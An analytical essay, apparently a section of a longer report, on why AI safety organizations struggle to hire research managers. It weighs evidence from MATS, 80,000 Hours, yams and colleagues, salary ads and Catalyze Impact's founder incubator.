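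Job advertisements have a similar weakness as evidence. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, an analysis of three years of postings on the 80,000 Hours job board, found that leadership jobs most often call for management together with operations, strategy or policy skills, while research and technical skills matter little. But an employer may badly want to fill a role even if the vacancy isn't what most limits its work.

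The generalist view and MATS's view also overlap, since 80,000 Hours counts research managers among the generalists. Where they differ, which one is right probably depends on the organization. The guide mentions a nonprofit that plans to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 in a year. It has to hire more than three people a month, so a good recruiter may be its most urgent need. If all the new staff were researchers and each manager could supervise six, it would also need about seven more managers.

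The narrower claim about research managers has less support than the number of people repeating it suggests. The January 2026 article by 80,000 Hours calls research management "a substantial bottleneck", but it is based on a conversation with Kidd. It says his views match what 80,000 Hours hears from other leaders but doesn't name them, so it is only partly independent support. It also describes shortages of executives, founders, field-builders, communicators and mid-career professionals, which can't all be the tightest limit. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* cites only Kidd. Anthropic's 2024 notes are better evidence because the team was describing its own hiring, although an employer trying to fill a job has some reason to make it sound important.

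## Why the posts are hard to fill and what has been tried

In 2024, yams and colleagues found that too few Amplifiers were arriving from other fields, and too few technical staff were moving into management, to meet the demand at AI safety organizations. They still thought these organizations could often hire Amplifiers from other industries, which train managers in large numbers. Organizations had often done so successfully, even when the people they hired had little exposure to AI safety, so the field might not need to train its own Amplifiers. Other roles were harder to fill this way. Connectors were nearly impossible to recruit from outside the field, and a good Iterator might need six months or more of extra training.

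Part of this puzzle arises because they treat the abundance of soft skills as evidence that Amplifiers are plentiful. An Amplifier also needs some technical knowledge, and people with both are much rarer.

### Two kinds of skill in one person

Anthropic's interpretability team had trouble filling its manager post in 2024 because of the combination of things it wanted, according to its hiring notes in the comments to yams and colleagues. The manager had to have worked in a research or engineering environment, have managed people and projects and enjoyed it, and be enthusiastic about the team's research agenda. As a made-up example, if one in five of 1,000 experienced managers has the right background, and one in 20 of those cares enough about the mission to change jobs, only ten are left.

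Some of these gaps are easier to close than others. Kidd told Haimes that people can pick up great operations skills by joining a well-run organization, but that technical skills are harder to learn on the job. Learning about AI safety seems to take less time, and yams and colleagues suggest an introductory course. So the people in short supply are probably good managers with a background in science or engineering, whether or not they already know AI safety.

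Some employers were more pessimistic, telling yams and colleagues that research vision and taste seemed to be "anticorrelated" with collaborative skills such as compromise. But this could be a selection effect. People with neither strength rarely get an interview, so among interviewees the two will look like a trade-off even if they are unrelated in the wider population.

### Preference and status

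Many people come to AI safety because they want to do research. yams and colleagues noticed large numbers of aspiring Connectors applying to MATS and similar programs, although few organizations wanted to hire them. Kidd told Haimes that most Amplifiers, himself included, are "researchers who burned out from research" but liked working with people and found their niche. If that is the usual route, the supply of managers depends on how many people became researchers some years earlier, so a fast-growing field will tend to be short of managers.

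MATS did little to change this in 2024. It decided to favor Iterators in admissions and to avoid choices that "might select strongly against Amplifiers".

Kidd also sees a large gap in status between researchers and everyone else. Members of his team told him that people at an AI safety office looked disappointed to hear they worked in operations, and Haimes had heard something similar from someone at another organization. Kidd partly blames podcasts such as 80,000 Hours's for interviewing only researchers, though he said he might be overgeneralizing. Haimes's more practical explanation for the choice of guests was that a researcher with a new paper gives the host a ready-made theme.

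Haimes suggested that this stigma was keeping Amplifiers from applying for operations jobs. Kidd answered that MATS had recently hired only 2 to 3% of its operations applicants, so stigma didn't seem to be reducing the number of qualified applicants. For comparison, he put the acceptance rate for MATS fellows at about 7%.

This is decent evidence that MATS can fill its operations posts, but it doesn't settle the matter for Amplifiers. Kidd himself insists that operations is a different job. Plenty of operations professionals may apply to MATS while people with a machine learning degree avoid anything that looks like support work, and Haimes was asking about the second group. A hiring rate is also hard to interpret on its own. At 2.5% there are 40 applicants for each hire, and the other 39 could include ten excellent candidates or none. MATS could learn more by counting how many applicants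 for its research manager posts were good enough to hire. Low status probably deters some people, but so far the evidence is a few anecdotes, mostly about operations.

### Training and references

Kidd told Haimes that the field had no good training process for Amplifiers and had more programs for founders than for them. He was writing an article about what such training might look like, and thought it could differ radically from a research fellowship because an Amplifier's output isn't research. Haimes added that the feedback would be slower and fuzzier. MATS has since added a field-building track, but it is too new to have results.

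A lack of training may not explain much of the shortage. According to yams and colleagues, Amplifiers develop mainly by doing the job and taking on more responsibility, and employers in other industries already offer that experience. Training would do more for researchers who want to start managing than for people who have managed engineers for ten years.

Experienced managers from outside the field may have more trouble finding someone to vouch for them, and employers rely heavily on the word of people they trust. A product manager at a bank has no equivalent of the reference a research fellow can get from a well-known mentor during a three-month program. Some of the employers John Teichman interviewed for MATS suggested four-week work trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many candidates as a fellowship does. They seem to have had researchers in mind, but a trial could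 also help an unknown manager who could get a month away from their current job.

### Asking for less

The growing organizations that gave up on finding research vision in their Amplifiers prioritized cooperation because the job strictly required it. They worried that people with strong opinions on AI safety strategy might work less readily with the existing leaders. In a comment, yams cited Google DeepMind as another employer that had made its management jobs less demanding, by separating "People Managers" from "Research Leads".

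Splitting the job this way widens the pool of candidates, but the team then needs two people, one of whom must still have good research judgement. DeepMind can afford the second salary more easily than a nonprofit with 15 staff. yams didn't report whether DeepMind or the growing organizations filled their posts faster as a result, or how their teams did afterwards.

### Promoting researchers and hiring from other fields

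Many organizations promote managers from their own staff. yams thought this worked best for organizations with many associates who had been there for more than a year and had the necessary soft skills. A promoted researcher already has the technical background and their colleagues' trust. They still have to learn management, but if Kidd is right, that is easier to learn at work than the technical side.

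The organizations that most need Amplifiers have few people to promote. One that has grown from 10 to 20 staff in a year has at most ten people who have been there for the whole year, including the founders. Some of the non-founders will have joined because they wanted to do research.

MATS has had some success with hiring from outside the field. Some of its research managers came from consulting and technology startups, Kidd told Haimes, and some members of the MATS team moved into AI safety in their late fifties or early sixties after long careers elsewhere. But MATS is well known, and its fellows have mentors to judge their research. A small organization with an overstretched research lead would take a bigger risk by hiring the same person.

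### A three-month contract

Fellowships need managers for only a few months at a time, so researchers could try the job without giving up research, as a former research manager at MARS argued on LessWrong in May 2026. The post is for researchers with some experience but no full-time job yet, and it compares a contract of about three months with spending the same time as a fellowship participant.

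The main attraction of working as a contract manager is seeing five research groups at work, each with its own mentor, habits and mistakes. A researcher would need more than a year to take part in five projects. The manager also gets to know five mentors, who may write recommendations, and 15 to 20 participants, some of whom will end up at organizations the manager wants to join. Managing five teams that produced several conference papers also looks good in an application for a senior post or a grant.

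The former manager admits that the comparison isn't meant to be fair and partly strawmans the alternative. It leaves out internships and independent research, and mentions the downsides only briefly. A contract manager makes no progress on their own research, may lose momentum on existing projects and may find managing people emotionally taxing. The former manager also concedes that a fellowship can lead to a job with the mentor's organization, and recommends that researchers get a first-author paper at a leading conference before taking a contract.

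That last piece of advice seems right, since employers will want some proof that a candidate can do research. The claim about breadth is weaker. A manager who meets five groups every week learns a lot about how projects go wrong, but much less about designing experiments than someone who has run five.

Contracts would ease the shortage mostly for the fellowships. The researcher is expected to return to research afterwards, so a growing organization that needs a permanent manager gains only if some researchers change their minds. The former manager hopes some will, and is considering it too, but gives no figures on how many have.

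### Pay

Operations jobs typically pay much less than technical ones. Kidd told Haimes that MATS follows the market on this, though it gives staff incentives to take on project management. An Amplifier's job falls somewhere between operations and technical work, so an employer that bases the salary on operations pay will probably lose candidates who could also work as engineers.

Advertisements for related jobs give a rough idea of what research managers might be paid. A closed advertisement from Kairos, a nonprofit that runs AI safety training programs, offered $90,000 to $150,000 for a founding generalist. Catalyze Impact's *Catalyze is hiring* (2025) offered about $75,000 to $150,000 for people to run its program for new founders or to select the founders. A job board's copy of Constellation Institute's *Talent Mobilization Program Coordinator* lists $105,000 to $133,000 for a post in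 Berkeley. None of these jobs involves managing research projects, so a research manager's pay could well be different.

Someone with an engineering background could take a large pay cut. Ronak Mehta, who founded an AI safety startup, estimated in a 2026 account of closing it that the three jobs Mehta did there would have cost nearly $1 million a year at industry rates, or more than $300,000 each. But researchers at nonprofits often give up industry salaries too. Pay would explain why management posts are harder to fill than research posts only if the same organizations paid managers less than researchers, and these advertisements don't show that.

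### Founding new organizations

Catalyze Impact has a different approach. It doesn't train research managers. It helps people found new safety organizations by finding them co-founders, advisers and early funding. In Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator Pilot Program*, a 2023 funding proposal, the argument starts from a lack of jobs. Talented researchers were working independently or leaving the field because they couldn't find a post, and senior people with a mortgage and a family were unlikely to move into AI safety without one. Existing organizations weren't growing fast enough to change this, often because growing is hard and isn't always the best thing for a particular organization. (Kidd was on Catalyze's advisory board, so its view isn't fully independent of his.)

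The pilot ran from November 2024 to February 2025, first online and then in London. It drew more than 200 applicants, and Catalyze Impact introduced 11 organizations that came out of it. They ranged from Luthien, which was building tools to keep untrusted AI systems under control, to Netholabs, which records the brain activity of mice.

Participants estimated that the program had sped up their progress by an average of 11 months. Since it lasted about three months, this implies that they would otherwise have needed about 14 months to get equally far. Catalyze Impact later wrote that the program had either made the founding possible or sped it up by an average of 11 months, so it is unclear how the average accounts for founders who wouldn't otherwise have started. These self-estimates have the same weakness as those of MATS fellows. Founders also know little about their progress until they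 try to raise money or find users.

Catalyze Impact had set itself some harder targets, including that at least 30% of the organizations (at least four of the 11) would each raise more than $1 million within a year. In an early progress report, it highlighted three promising ones, which had raised nearly $190,000, $110,000 and $15,000 from its funding network.

The three have since had mixed fortunes:

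- **Luthien** raised the most. In *Luthien is transitioning to a public benefit corporation* (2026), it announced that it was giving up its nonprofit structure, partly because it had joined another startup program that required a for-profit company. Its founder, Jai Dhyani, has since started a new organization, Separatrix, and in a funding proposal Dhyani describes Luthien as a previous project and refers readers to a post-mortem.
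- **Coordinal Research** wanted to automate safety research. Coordinal Research began as a merger of Mehta's Lyra Research, one of the 11, with Vectis AI. Mehta's co-founder, Jacques Thibodeau, had founded another of the 11. They parted in October 2025, a second partnership ended in January 2026, and Mehta began winding the company down that spring after Coefficient Giving turned down a $1 million budget.
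- **Wiser Human** finished its funded project, a paper on giving AI agents a way to escalate conflicts between their task and the rules. Wiser Human plans to continue this work.

Startups often fail, and the failure rate for all 11 organizations can't be estimated from the three that Catalyze chose to highlight. Mehta still credits Catalyze with introductions to great people, but thinks that "you need a cofounder" is partly a hedge for funders. Mehta also describes trying to build an organization while raising money and working as both a research engineer and a senior cloud engineer, often alone.

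### Do new organizations need fewer managers?

The founders of a new organization can supervise its first few researchers, but some of them could have been managers at existing organizations instead. For its pilot, Catalyze Impact wanted technical founders with an aptitude for research management and generalist founders with about two years of project management experience. Growing organizations look for much the same people, and Catalyze was also competing for them in September 2025, when it advertised two posts that both required solid project and people management skills.

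If a founder could have managed six researchers at an existing organization that had the money and the applicants, the new organization would have to employ six before it offered as many supervised places. Some of the 11 were planning for fewer. Live Theory, for instance, told Catalyze Impact that it wanted money to support about four researchers and developers. This suggests that a new organization has to survive and grow for a while before it eases the shortage. The comparison is unfair to founders who would never have taken a management job, and it leaves out the value of pursuing ideas that existing organizations had ignored.

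An organization that grows needs managers too. Luthien planned to use part of its next $500,000 to hire at least one "PM" (a project or product manager) to coordinate work with its partners. Mehta's $1 million budget included a half-time chief operating officer for a team of about five. yams and colleagues saw a strong need for Amplifiers at organizations with 20 staff. If all 11 organizations reached that size, they would be looking for at least 11 Amplifiers.
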